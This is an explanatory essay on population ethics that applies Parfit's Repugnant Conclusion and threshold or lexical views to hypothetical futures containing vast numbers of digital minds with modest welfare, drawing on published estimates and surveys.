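# Threshold views in population ethics and how they rank futures with many low-welfare digital minds

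## What is being compared when two futures contain different minds?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with choices that affect who will exist, how many will exist and how well their lives will go. Its basic task is to rank possible futures with different inhabitants. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gave the subject its modern form. Most of the field's standard cases concern human beings, but the same cases can feature digital minds, which are computer systems capable of subjective experience, whether or not any exist yet. If such minds are possible, they might one day far outnumber human beings, and their lives might be only modestly good. Would such a future be better than one with a much smaller population in which everyone flourishes?

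A threshold view ranks futures by whether lives pass some level of quality, as well as by total welfare. Adding more lives therefore may not make up for a loss of quality, or for the presence of very bad lives, even when total welfare rises.

### How good a life is for the one who lives it

A welfare level is how good a whole life is for the one who lives it. A person can therefore have a miserable decade and still have a high welfare level, and a mind that exists for an hour has a welfare level too. Parfit's 1984 diagrams show people's quality of life during some period, which causes no problem when everyone lives about equally long. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius uses the same kind of diagram to show lifetime welfare, which is a safer measure when lives may differ greatly in length.

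The definition doesn't specify what makes a life good. Hedonists count only happiness and suffering. Other philosophers also count friendship, knowledge or achievement, and Parfit used the deliberately loose phrase "the amount of whatever makes life worth living" to include these goods.

The neutral level, set at 0, separates lives worth living from lives that are worse than nothing for those who live them. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, describes 0 as the state in which it is a matter of indifference whether one continues to exist. Parfit's example of a life below 0 is a child with so many diseases that he never develops, lives only a few years and suffers pain that nobody can fully relieve. A life just above 0 is still slightly good for whoever lives it.

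### How good a future is

One future can be worse than another without being worse for anybody. Parfit argued for this with an example of two medical programmes. Two rare conditions in women each cause the same disability in a child. Doctors can treat one during pregnancy. The other has no treatment but passes within two months, so a woman who has it can avoid the disability by waiting to conceive, though she will then have a different child. There is money to test for only one condition, and either programme would mean that 1,000 children a year are born without the disability instead of with it.

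Cutting funding for the pregnancy tests is worse for the children whom doctors would otherwise have cured. Cutting funding for the tests before conception is not worse for the disabled children born as a result, because they would not otherwise have existed and their lives are worth living. Parfit still judged the two programmes equally worthwhile. If he was right, an outcome can be just as bad even if no one in it would otherwise have been better off.

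When two futures have no inhabitant in common, nobody gains or loses if one exists instead of the other, so the comparison has to concern the futures themselves. Some philosophers doubt that such a comparison makes sense. Peter Geach and Judith Jarvis Thomson held that things are never simply good, but only good in some respect, as a pen is good of its kind or a meal is good for someone. Huemer replies that he has considered this and still finds that he understands the question of which future is better, but that will not persuade anyone who shares the doubt. Parfit (2016) gives a better reply in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, which is that if no future is better or worse in an impersonal sense, then a world full of suffering is no worse than a world of very good lives.

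"Better" here describes how good an outcome is, not whether someone ought to bring it about. Rights, promises and fairness may affect what someone ought to do without affecting how good the result is, and Parfit took seriously the view that one should sometimes choose the worse of two outcomes. Comparisons in population ethics therefore include the qualification "if other things are equal".

### The total view and three example futures

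The simplest way to get from the goodness of lives to the goodness of futures is to add. On the total view, one future is better than another if and only if its sum of welfare is greater. If a future contains n lives with welfare levels w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ, its value is

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ,

which equals the number of lives multiplied by their average level.

Ranking futures by average welfare alone ignores the number of people, which has to matter at least where suffering is concerned. Parfit described two hells. In one, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years. In the other, ten million people suffer equally intense agony for fifty years minus a day. The average life is very slightly less bad in the larger hell, yet that hell is plainly worse. Parfit used the case against a kind of social contract theory, but it is an equally strong objection to ranking by averages.

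Three imaginary futures show the effect of adding up welfare. The first, Few, contains 10 billion minds, all with excellent lives. The second, Many, contains 10 trillion digital minds whose lives are only just worth living. The third, Mixed, is the same as Many except that 10 billion of its minds have lives far worse than no life at all.

| Future | Minds and welfare levels | Total welfare | Average level |
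|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 10 billion at 100 | 1 trillion | 100 |
| Many | 10 trillion at 2 | 20 trillion | 2 |
| Mixed | 9.99 trillion at 2, and 10 billion at −50 | 19.48 trillion | 1.948 |

The total view therefore ranks Many first, Mixed second and Few a distant last. A life at level 100 counts for as much as fifty lives at level 2, so 500 billion minds at level 2 would equal Few, and Many has twenty times that number. The terrible lives in Mixed reduce the total only slightly. Each mind moved from 2 to −50 lowers it by 52 units, and together they lower it by 520 billion, or 2.6 per cent of the total for Many. Only one mind in a thousand has such a life, but those minds are as numerous as the whole population of Few.

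### The Repugnant Conclusion

However good the lives in the smaller future are, the larger future will have a greater total of welfare if it contains enough lives with welfare even slightly above 0. The total view therefore implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For "any possible population of at least ten billion people" with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living". In his analogy, the greatest quantity of milk might be in a vast heap of bottles that each hold a single drop.

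Parfit called this claim the Repugnant Conclusion because he found it very hard to accept, and most philosophers who have written about it agree. Part of the objection is that the larger world seems worse, whatever its size. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, explored the source of that thought. He imagined a world of lives containing nothing bad and almost nothing good, only "muzak and potatoes". Each life is barely worth living, and most of the best things in life have vanished. He then imagined that each person had, just once, one of the best experiences or activities. Their lives would still be barely worth living, and it would still be hard to believe that this world was better than one of ten billion excellent lives, but he found that belief less repugnant. If his reaction is typical, people object to losing certain goods as well as to the low quality of each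 life.

Parfit had a similar reaction about a single life. He would choose a century of ecstasy over an eternity of muzak and potatoes, even though each day of the eternity would be worth living.

Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) point out in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that this is a problem for anyone who thinks welfare matters when everything else is equal, not only for utilitarians. Replying that nobody could ever create such a large population does not help much. Parfit granted that limited resources rule the choice out in practice, but he regarded this as a technical obstacle. The example only requires that people can imagine a life barely worth living and imagine that there are very many such lives.

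### Why some philosophers accept it

The strongest case for the Repugnant Conclusion does not assume the total view. Huemer derives it from three principles that most people would accept if they met them separately:

- If everyone in a world becomes better off and new people with worthwhile lives join them, the result is better.
- If two worlds have the same population, and one has higher total welfare, higher average welfare and a more equal distribution, that one is better.
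- If x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.

His own example starts from a million people at level 100, but the argument also works from Few to Many. Consider an intermediate future in which the 10 billion minds in Few are at level 101 instead of 100, and another 9.99 trillion minds exist at level 1. By the first principle, this future is better than Few. It has 10 trillion minds, with a total welfare of 11 trillion and an average of 1.1. Many has the same number of minds, all at level 2, so its total and average are higher and there is no inequality. By the second principle, Many is therefore better than the intermediate future, and by the third, it is better than Few.

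The argument is valid, so an opponent has to reject a premise. Parfit discussed a very similar argument, also running from level 100 to level 2. He accepted its first step but rejected its second, because he thought a world where everyone is at level 2 would have lost all the best things in life. This answers the argument, but it requires him to say that a world can become worse when the same number of people have more welfare in total and share it more equally. As Budolfson and Spears (2022) note in their survey of the question, *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, formal proofs show that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion always means rejecting something else.

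Huemer also gives reasons to distrust the recoil. People may be asking themselves which world they would like to live in, which ignores how many people each world contains. They cannot picture a billion lives as different from a million. They are also bad at seeing how small quantities add up. For example, a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if folded fifty times. Finally, they may mistake a slightly good life for a slightly bad one.

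Parfit answers the worry about large numbers by saying that people need not imagine the number, because they believe that no number would be enough. This seems only half successful. It shows that the belief is intelligible, but people could still find it attractive because they fail to grasp large numbers. Even so, explaining away an intuition gives nobody a reason to believe the opposite, so the positive case for Many still depends on arguments like the one from the three principles. The worry about slightly good lives is harder to answer. Huemer's example is mistaking a life at −1 for one at 2. If the minds in Many were really at −1, its total welfare would be −10 trillion.

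In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 other philosophers and economists take a more modest position. They neither endorse nor reject the conclusion, but agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that the theory's other properties may be decisive. By that standard, ranking Few above Many is not enough to establish a threshold view, because the view's other consequences must also be tolerable.

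### What the numbers assume

The levels 100, 2 and −50 are stipulated rather than measured, and they presuppose a scale on which one life can be exactly fifty times as good as another. Parfit used such figures for convenience, though he believed that lives are only roughly comparable, and by 2016 he thought the figures could mislead. He wrote that five minutes of ecstasy could not be precisely 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement, because there is no exact ratio to find, even with full information. Some of the signatories led by Zuber have a more basic doubt, about whether "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context.

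A single additive scale also makes a substantive assumption, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* compares to the Archimedean property of the real numbers: for any positive x and y, some whole number n makes n times x greater than y. If x is 2 and y is a trillion, a large enough population at level 2 ranks above Few. Someone who holds that no number of such lives could match Few must deny either that the value of a future is the sum of its welfare levels or that the two kinds of life belong on one scale.

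The numbers also don't show what the lives contain. Parfit distinguished three forms that a world of lives barely worth living could take. The lives might be wonderful but extremely short, or long and full of splendid things that terrible things almost cancel out, or drab. He came to think that the clearest case of drab lives was that of beings psychologically much simpler than humans, with slight pleasures like those of a lizard basking in the sun. At level 2, all three versions of Many have the same total, so they are equally good on the total view. A philosopher who cares which goods a life contains may well rank them differently.

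## Why might a future contain very many digital minds with modest welfare?

The claim that a future might contain very many digital minds with modest welfare depends on two predictions, one about how many digital minds there will be and one about how well their lives will go. Each prediction needs its own argument, because someone could expect trillions of digital minds but expect them to flourish, or to suffer.

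### Copying, speed and shared resources

A computer can copy a program exactly and almost instantly if there is hardware to run the copy. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that a digital population could therefore grow as much in part of a human lifetime as a human population does over several centuries. If a mind earns more than its hardware costs, someone has a reason to make another. Copying could continue until the wages of digital minds fell to roughly the cost of running them.

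A fixed supply of energy and hardware can also support more minds if each one needs less. Digital minds would not need food, and virtual goods could replace houses and cars. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

Computer chips cycle millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a person. At a thousand times human speed, one mind would live through a thousand subjective years in a calendar year, or a thousand minds could take turns living one subjective year each. But doubling the speed takes roughly twice the hardware, at least at first. Higher speed therefore fits more life into each calendar year but does little to increase the amount of life each unit of hardware supports per year of use.

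### Estimates of the numbers

The discussion so far concerns what would be possible if enough people wanted it. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, instead tries to predict how many such systems people will run. The count covers AI systems that show several of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. A system can show these traits without feeling anything, so the systems counted are only candidates for having welfare.

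Shiller's first method starts from demand. For each of a range of uses, from virtual friends to military drones, the inputs include when a viable product will appear, how many potential customers it will have, how fast they will adopt it and what fraction of the products will count as minds. A simulation draws random values for each input from a range. For robot pets, for example, Shiller assumes a 50 per cent chance that no viable product ever appears, and a ceiling on adoption of between 10 and 30 per cent of the target customers. Shiller acknowledges that these are educated guesses.

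The second method starts from supply:

number of minds running at once = total computing power × share used for digital minds ÷ computing power per mind.

In Shiller's moderate scenario, the world's AI chips can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations per second in 2050. If 0.01 per cent of this capacity went to digital minds, and each mind needed 1.4 × 10¹² operations per second, there would be 2.3 billion minds. That is about enough computing power per mind for a small language model, Llama-2 7B, to process 100 fragments of text a second. If each mind needed as much as a human brain, which Shiller estimates at 10¹⁵ operations per second, there would be only about 3 million.

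| Year | Demand: median | Demand: mean | Demand: high | Supply: moderate, small-model benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 42.5 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12.1 billion | 91.3 billion | 2.3 billion |

The high figures add together the 97.5th percentile for every use, so they correspond to a future in which every product does extraordinarily well at once. The 10 trillion minds in Many are still about 110 times the high figure for 2050. The supply method can produce populations that large, but only on generous assumptions. Shiller thinks the share of computing power is most likely between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent. Within that range, the largest figure for 2050 is 2.2 trillion, which requires both the most optimistic chip scenario and the small-model benchmark. The most pessimistic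 combination gives about a thousand minds.

These figures are for a particular year or moment, but a future's population includes everyone who ever lives in it. If 1.34 billion minds were running, the median for 2050, and each were replaced by a new one every day, 10 trillion would have existed after about twenty years. (This assumes that each replacement counts as a new mind, which depends on how one counts copies.) Shulman and Bostrom think rapid turnover is plausible because companies could delete an obsolete mind and immediately run a better one on the same hardware. A total that large therefore seems much easier to reach through short lives than through trillions of minds running at once.

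Shiller expects demand to be a tighter limit than hardware. A person only has time for so many virtual friends, so the number of minds in social roles is limited by the number of humans. Research and simulated societies don't have this limit. They add little to the median estimate, because they may never involve digital minds, but they raise the mean considerably. A population on the scale of Many would probably have to come from uses like these.

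Whether any such system would have experiences is a separate question. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, scientists and other academics. Respondents gave a median probability of 90 per cent that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience, and 73 per cent that someone would eventually create one. Their median probability that this would happen was 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

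Caviola and Saad then asked the participants to suppose that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. A being's welfare capacity is how much welfare it can gain or lose. The median answers were one year to match a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. The participants disagreed greatly about the time needed to match a trillion humans, and the mean was almost 500 years even without those who answered "never".

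One participant defended the fast ten-year forecast by arguing that a trillion minds, each using as much computing power as a human brain, would need 10²⁷ operations per second in total. That is about a third of the world's computing capacity in 2050 in Shiller's most optimistic scenario, and about thirty times the world's capacity in the moderate one. The participant also expected more efficient algorithms, which would narrow the gap, but the forecast still looks optimistic about hardware. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already thought digital minds likely or important.

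The survey is also limited as evidence about Many because Caviola and Saad told participants to consider only minds with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human. They wanted to avoid disputes about large populations of minds that each have very little of it. One participant objected that simpler conscious systems would probably come first, and that within a year or two their total welfare capacity could be comparable with humanity's. That is only one person's guess, but it concerns the kind of population in Many more directly than the headline forecasts do.

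### Why their lives might be only modestly good

A mind's life might be only slightly good because the mind has little capacity for welfare, or because its circumstances waste a large capacity. The first reason is directly connected to numbers. In Shiller's supply estimates, a given amount of computing power runs about 700 times as many minds on the small-model benchmark as on the human-brain benchmark, so the largest populations consist of small systems. Shiller also expects that if computing power becomes plentiful, people may run large numbers of minds that each contribute only a little to some larger project. Nobody knows how welfare varies with computing power, but it would be surprising if the simplest minds had the highest welfare.

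Narrow work is a reason to expect modest welfare even in more capable minds. If friendship, love and understanding are part of a good life, a mind that does nothing but check invoices will miss most of them. Shiller expects virtual employees to have weaker personalities and less consistent goals of their own than virtual friends. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants thought monotonous tasks could make digital minds bored or frustrated, while others thought such minds might be emotionally flat or mildly content once trained.

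Their lives may also be short. Shiller guesses that a virtual pet might run for 5 to 100 hours in the year someone buys it, and a virtual friend for about six hours a week. A mind that exists for 20 hours can accumulate only a little welfare unless it runs very fast or has unusually intense experiences. Its life could still be one of the wonderful but extremely short lives that Parfit described.

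None of these considerations shows that the lives would be above 0. Developers who care only about performance have no particular reason to make minds whose lives are slightly good rather than slightly bad. When Caviola and Saad asked about the net welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first, the mean answer was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral, and a fifth of respondents expected the balance to be negative. Optimists noted that happy minds might work better and that digital minds might be able to modify themselves, while pessimists pointed to mistreatment and possible suffering during training. A mixture of excellent and terrible lives could also produce a slightly positive total, so these answers don't clearly support predicting Many rather than Mixed.

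### Could digital minds have much better lives than humans?

Shulman and Bostrom argue the opposite, that digital minds could become "super-beneficiaries", beings that derive far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. Some of their reasons concern pleasure. Boredom and tolerance limit human enjoyment, and a designer could leave them out. Evolution may also have made human pains more intense than human pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal improves them nearly as much, so animals needed a stronger signal to avoid the fire than to seek the meal. A designer would be free to create pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

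Their argument doesn't depend on hedonism. If welfare means getting what one wants, a designer could create minds with desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. This example seems to me weaker than the one about pleasure, because many people would doubt that such a mind has an excellent life, and some philosophers exclude unreasonable desires for this reason. On theories that count knowledge, achievement or friendship as part of welfare, digital minds could also exceed the human range, by understanding more and having deeper friendships that last far longer.

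Most of Caviola and Saad's participants were sceptical about minds with more than 1,000 times human welfare capacity. Their median estimate was that such minds would account for 7.5 per cent of all digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind, and the most common answer was zero. Some expected technical obstacles. Others thought companies would have little reason to pay for enormous welfare when cheaper systems could do the work. Others thought welfare might grow more slowly than computing power, and a few doubted that the phrase "1,000 times the welfare capacity of a human" is meaningful.

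The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Shulman and Bostrom are discussing what mature technology would allow, while the participants were predicting a single decade. The objection about incentives is the most likely to still apply after that decade, since a company that buys labour isn't trying to make the workers happy. That objection would be much weaker if happier minds worked better, or if making them happy cost almost nothing.

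Shulman and Bostrom also define super-beneficiaries by their efficiency, and a mind can be very efficient without having a very good life. If a digital mind at level 2 uses a thousandth of the resources that a human at level 100 uses, it produces twenty times as much welfare per unit of resources. Part of their case therefore supports Many.

### The trade-off between numbers and welfare

Suppose 1,000 units of hardware can run either one mind at welfare level 100 or a larger number of minds at level 2. If each small mind needs 1 unit, the hardware can run 1,000 of them, with a total welfare of 2,000. Few and Many are in the same proportion. If each small mind needs 20 units, the hardware can run 50, and their total welfare is 100, the same as the large mind's. If each needs 100 units, it can run only ten, and the total falls to 20. Each small mind has a fiftieth of the large mind's welfare,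 so the small minds produce a greater total only if each needs less than a fiftieth of the hardware.

More generally, the greatest total comes from vast numbers of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than computing power as minds get bigger, and from a few giant minds if it grows faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best size turned out to be the human one. One objection to super-beneficiaries is that welfare may grow more slowly than computing power, which is a reason to doubt that giant minds will have enormous welfare. But if it does, anyone who wants the greatest total also has a reason to build something like Many.

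Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (*Ethics, Policy & Environment*), considers how utilitarians should compare humans with large populations of small animals or AI systems. He assumes classical utilitarianism, which combines hedonism and the total view with the claim that people ought to bring about the best outcome. On this view, if each human would have more pleasure than each ant but a huge population of ants would have more in total, we should bring about the ants rather than the humans, other things being equal. By the same reasoning, microbes or AI systems could take priority over insects if there were enough of them and they could feel anything at all. Sebo argues that utilitarians should accept this implication if ants have more total pleasure than humans, but he doesn't claim that they do.

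The ants differ from the people in most versions of the Repugnant Conclusion, because an ant with very little welfare may be doing as well as an ant can, and it isn't deprived by lacking music or friendship. Parfit's lizard in the sun is similar, and a simple digital mind might be too. The objection that each inhabitant's life has gone badly by the standards of its kind then no longer applies, though one can still object that a world of such beings would lack the best things in life.

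Sebo thinks utilitarians may still have practical reasons to favour humans for now, because people often don't know how to help insects, and because what happens to humanity will probably determine how many sentient beings exist later and how well they live. The first reason applies differently to digital minds, since a developer chooses what kind of mind to build and how many copies to run. Developers therefore have far more power over the lives of digital minds than anyone has over those of ants, though perhaps no more knowledge of what would be good for them.

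## What do Parfit's threshold principles say?

Anyone who thinks Few is better than Many, however many minds Many contains, needs a principle that a greater total of welfare cannot override. The positive threshold principle meets this need by holding that enough lives above some high level are better than any number of lives that are worth living but far below it. The negative threshold principle is about terrible lives, so it is relevant to Mixed. It holds that enough lives below some very bad level make a future worse in a way that no number of mildly good lives can make up for.

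Parfit did not use either name for these principles. In 2016 he stated the positive principle as the "Imprecise Lexical View". There is much less support in the same paper for the negative principle. After explaining what it means for one kind of thing to be lexically better than another, he adds only that there is a similar sense of "lexically worse than".

Parfit was still working on population ethics when he died in 2017. Theory X was his name for a satisfactory theory of population, which would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion among other problems. In *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Beard and Kaczmarek reconstruct where his work was heading, partly from an unpublished manuscript called "Towards Theory X". They think the theory may include a special concern for suffering, but concede that he never clearly said so.

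The manuscript also describes a hierarchy of thresholds for comparing a superior kind of good with a lesser kind. Beard and Kaczmarek give a version adapted to risky choices. Without the probabilities, it has five tiers, which depend on how different the two goods are:

1. If they differ very little, a large enough quantity of the lesser good is better.
2. If they differ somewhat more, it is indeterminate whether a large enough quantity is better or only roughly comparable.
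3. Further on, no quantity of the lesser good is better, and the most it can be is roughly comparable.
4. After that, it is indeterminate whether the lesser good is roughly comparable at best or simply worse.
5. If they differ very greatly, every quantity of the lesser good is worse.

The positive threshold principle describes the fifth tier. Such a threshold is a wide range of welfare levels with no sharp boundaries, so Parfit did not have to name an exact level at which lives start to count for far more.

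### The loss of the best things in life

The idea began in 1986, when Parfit proposed a principle he called Perfectionism. According to this principle, a change that destroys one of "the best things in life" is a change for the worse, even if it brings a great net benefit to the people it affects. By the best things in life, Parfit meant creative activity and aesthetic experience of the best kinds, the best relationships, and whatever else does most to make life worth living.

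Parfit wanted this principle to resist a series of changes that leads from a world of excellent lives to a world of drab ones. In these changes, the best-off people lose a little, while an equally large group of worse-off people gain much more. One could object that the best-off people matter most, but he thought this "Elitist View" morally monstrous. Perfectionism allows a different objection. Suppose the world loses Mozart's music in the first change, Haydn's in the second, then Venice, then Verona. Losing Mozart might leave each person only slightly worse off, since many extra performances of Haydn could nearly compensate them. The perfectionist objects to the loss of Mozart's music itself, regardless of how much worse off it leaves anyone.

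A perfectionist has to object at the start of the series, when Mozart's music is lost, because the complaint is only plausible early on. Near the end, the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, and Parfit thought nobody could oppose great benefits to the worst-off people in order to save that.

This does not require that everyone have plenty of the best things. Parfit considered a world with twice as many people as another, all of them worse off, but only because they have the best things less often. They hear good music only a few times in their lives, whereas people in the smaller world often hear music that is nearly as good. If that were the only difference, he would no longer believe that the larger world was worse.

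His preference for a century of ecstasy over an endless life of muzak and potatoes rests on the same idea. Parfit denied that the two kinds of value lie on one scale. If they did, and each drab day added the same small amount of value, the endless life would eventually overtake the century, whose value is finite. He compared his view with John Stuart Mill's claim that human pleasures differ in quality from those of a pig. Henry Sidgwick had objected that comparing pleasures by quality comes down to comparing them by quantity. Parfit answered that this would follow only if the value of all pleasures lay on a single scale.

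Parfit was far from confident about Perfectionism, and wrote that it sometimes seemed to him "crazy". He worried that a perfectionist might rank preventing great suffering below creating great art, a view he associated with Nietzsche and rejected. He set this worry aside because the worlds he was comparing contained no such suffering, but it applies directly to Mixed. He also worried that good things don't fall into separate categories. Cardinal Newman could hold that the least sin is worse than any amount of pain, because sin and pain are so unlike each other. But there is a range of music between Mozart and muzak, including Haydn's and a great deal that is only slightly less good than Haydn's.

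### Why added lives keep their full value

A simpler way to keep Few above Many would be to let each further life count for less than the one before. The combined value of lives at level 2 might then approach a ceiling without ever passing it, just as the sum of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never rises above one. If the ceiling were lower than the value of Few, no number of such lives could make Many better than Few.

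Parfit rejected views of this kind. He argued that an extra life full of suffering is just as bad when a billion others are suffering as when nobody else is, so there is no limit to the total badness of terrible lives. He found it implausible to limit only the total value of good lives.

Beard and Kaczmarek show what goes wrong if the value of good lives is capped but the disvalue of terrible lives is not. Suppose good lives can contribute at most 1,000 units of value in total, while each terrible life subtracts one unit. A planet with billions of good lives and one terrible life might then be worth 900 units. Two thousand such planets would have 2,000 terrible lives, but their good lives could still contribute at most 1,000 units, so together they would be worth at most −1,000. Adding enough planets exactly like a very good one would therefore make the whole population very bad.

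Parfit had described a related problem in *Reasons and Persons* for views that set a separate ceiling for each period of time. He imagined an enormous population in which one person in ten billion has a life not worth living and nearly everyone else lives very well. Such a view implies that this outcome is very bad if everyone lives in the same century, but very good if they are spread over ten billion centuries. He called this the Absurd Conclusion.

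In 2016, Parfit proposed the Simple View instead. On this view, every life worth living is good in itself and makes the world better in one way. The value of such lives does not diminish, so their combined value has no upper limit. Each of the 10 trillion minds in Many therefore makes that future better in one way, and the last adds as much as the first. This avoids the problem with planets but makes the Repugnant Conclusion harder to escape, because if the total has no limit, enough minds would seem to outweigh Few.

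### Enough excellent lives against any number of lesser ones

The Imprecise Lexical View denies this. It combines the Simple View with the claim that the existence of many people with a high quality of life is better than that of any number of people whose lives are worth living but "in certain ways, much less good". This makes the lives of the first group lexically superior to those of the second. More of the lesser lives would always be better than fewer, but no number of them would be as good as enough of the excellent ones.

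Parfit's definition of lexical superiority is weaker than Newman's claim about sin because it includes the word "enough". Newman thought that a single sin, however slight, was worse than all the pain in the world. Parfit's definition requires only that enough of the better things would be better than any number of the others, so one excellent mind might not be better than Many. Parfit never said how many would be enough, though Few has ten billion people, the number he used when he stated the Repugnant Conclusion.

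In another respect, the view goes further than it needs to in order to reject the Repugnant Conclusion. At the end of the 2016 paper, Parfit extends it to larger populations whose lives are "well worth living" but of much lower quality. Raising every mind in Many from level 2 to level 20 might then not change how Many ranks against Few. Parfit doesn't say at what level the ranking would start to change.

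The 2016 view also differs slightly from Perfectionism, Parfit's 1986 view. Suppose Many also had a colony of ten thousand minds who composed and performed music as good as Mozart's. The best things in life would survive, so a Perfectionist could not object that they had been lost. But the 2016 view compares many excellent lives with any number of lesser ones, and ten thousand may not count as many. Beard and Kaczmarek interpret the 2016 view along the lines of Perfectionism. They hold that keeping half of the best things in life is lexically better than losing them all, and comparable with keeping them all, because it matters far more that these goods exist than how much of them there is. If they are right, a small number of excellent lives would remove much of the objection to Many.

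Beard and Kaczmarek use the example of nuclear war to show how much the Imprecise Lexical View can change the ranking of losses. Parfit had compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors might have a very long history ahead of them. Beard and Kaczmarek suppose instead that humanity survives the first war for millions of years, but that no life is ever again more than barely worth living. On the Imprecise Lexical View, the difference between peace and the first war would then be the greater one, because the first war would already end the best things in life.

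Many philosophers dismiss lexical views as incoherent, and they are right if the value of a future is a real number. By the Archimedean property, the value of enough lesser lives would then exceed any number, including the value of Few. But lexical views hold that no quantity of lesser lives could be as good as Few.

Parfit accepted this reasoning and concluded that numbers are the wrong way to represent such truths. In the manuscript that Beard and Kaczmarek quote, he explains goodness in terms of reasons: one thing is better than another if its features give people stronger reasons to choose it. The combined strength of the reasons for choosing certain things might have no limit, yet people might still have stronger reason to choose something else.

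To clarify this, Parfit borrows an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone judging a competition may have a reason to want a friend to win, but the role of judge is a reason to disregard the friendship altogether. The example shows that one reason can defeat another without the two being weighed on a common scale, but it less clearly supports Parfit's ranking of worlds. The judge's duty explains why the friendship is irrelevant, whereas nobody has an obvious duty to disregard mild pleasures when comparing two futures. Parfit himself claimed only that such reasons make sense.

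### Welfare with more than one dimension

Parfit's contradiction depends on giving each future a single number. It disappears if a life has two numbers, one for the best things in life and another for ordinary pleasures and comforts. Suppose each mind in Few has the pair (3, 40) and each mind in Many has (0, 2). Adding up each number separately gives these totals:

| Future | Best things in life | Ordinary goods |
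|---|---|---|
| Few | 30 billion | 400 billion |
| Many | 0 | 20 trillion |

We can rank the two futures by the first number and use the second only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Few is then better than Many. Making Many a million times larger would not change this, because its first number would still be zero. Yet each added mind raises the total of ordinary goods by exactly 2, however many minds there already are. Both halves of the Imprecise Lexical View are therefore true together.

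On this approach, the value of a future is still the sum of the welfare in it, so the approach is close to the total view. It rejects only the assumption that enough of any good can match any amount of another. It also means that no single number, such as 100, can describe how well a mind in Few is doing.

The dictionary rule is stricter than Parfit's principle, because under it a single mind at (3, 40) would outrank the whole of Many. A looser rule is closer to what he said. Under this looser rule, one future is better than another if it is ahead on the first number by at least 3 billion, or if it is ahead on one number and not behind on the other. Otherwise, neither is better. Few is still better than any number of minds at (0, 2). A single excellent mind is neither better nor worse than Many, but a billion excellent minds are enough to be better. Adding a mind with some good in its life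 and nothing bad always improves a future. The rule is also transitive, meaning that if one future is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

This proves that a lexical view can be consistent, but not that welfare really has a lexical structure. The ranking also depends on the minds in Many scoring exactly zero on the first scale. If each of them had one brief experience of great music, worth 0.01 on that scale, the 10 trillion minds would together have 100 billion units of the best things in life, more than three times as many as Few. Many would then be the better future, even though each of its minds has just one of the best experiences and the lives in Few are excellent. Parfit still found that hard to believe. To avoid this result, the first number would have to measure something that lives barely worth living can't contain even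 in small amounts.

### Is the threshold an amount of welfare or a kind of good?

The phrase "high quality of life" in Parfit's principle has two readings. On the quantitative reading, a life passes the threshold if it contains enough welfare from any source. On the qualitative reading, a life passes if it contains certain kinds of good, such as deep relationships or understanding, regardless of how much welfare it has.

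Parfit knew that a person could have a higher quality of life but less well-being. One person's life might contain better things than another's and still go worse, for instance because it is much shorter. He thought this was also why someone can care greatly about quality without being an elitist who cares most about the best-off people. But he stipulated that in his examples, people with a higher quality of life would also have more well-being. We therefore can't tell from most of his examples which reading he needed.

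Parfit described three forms that a world of lives barely worth living could take: Drab Z, Short-Lived Z and Roller-Coaster Z. He gave the lives in Drab Z to simpler beings because people with only muzak and potatoes might not have drab lives. People like us have inner resources. Some political prisoners have lived fairly good lives in solitary confinement, while others in such conditions would find life worse than nothing. Few is better than Drab Z on both readings, because the lives in Drab Z contain little welfare and none of the best things.

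The inhabitants of Short-Lived Z live only as long as some flowers bloom, perhaps for one happy day or one ecstatic hour. Parfit thought such lives too brief to be good, though he would not call them barely worth living. They fall below the threshold on the quantitative reading, but whether they do on the qualitative reading depends on which goods count, since an hour is long enough to hear a great piece of music but not to raise a child. A digital mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience about 42 days in that hour, which might be enough for a friendship. Parfit wrote that some of the best things in life would still exist in Short-Lived Z, and that it would be significantly less repugnant to rank it above a world of excellent lives.

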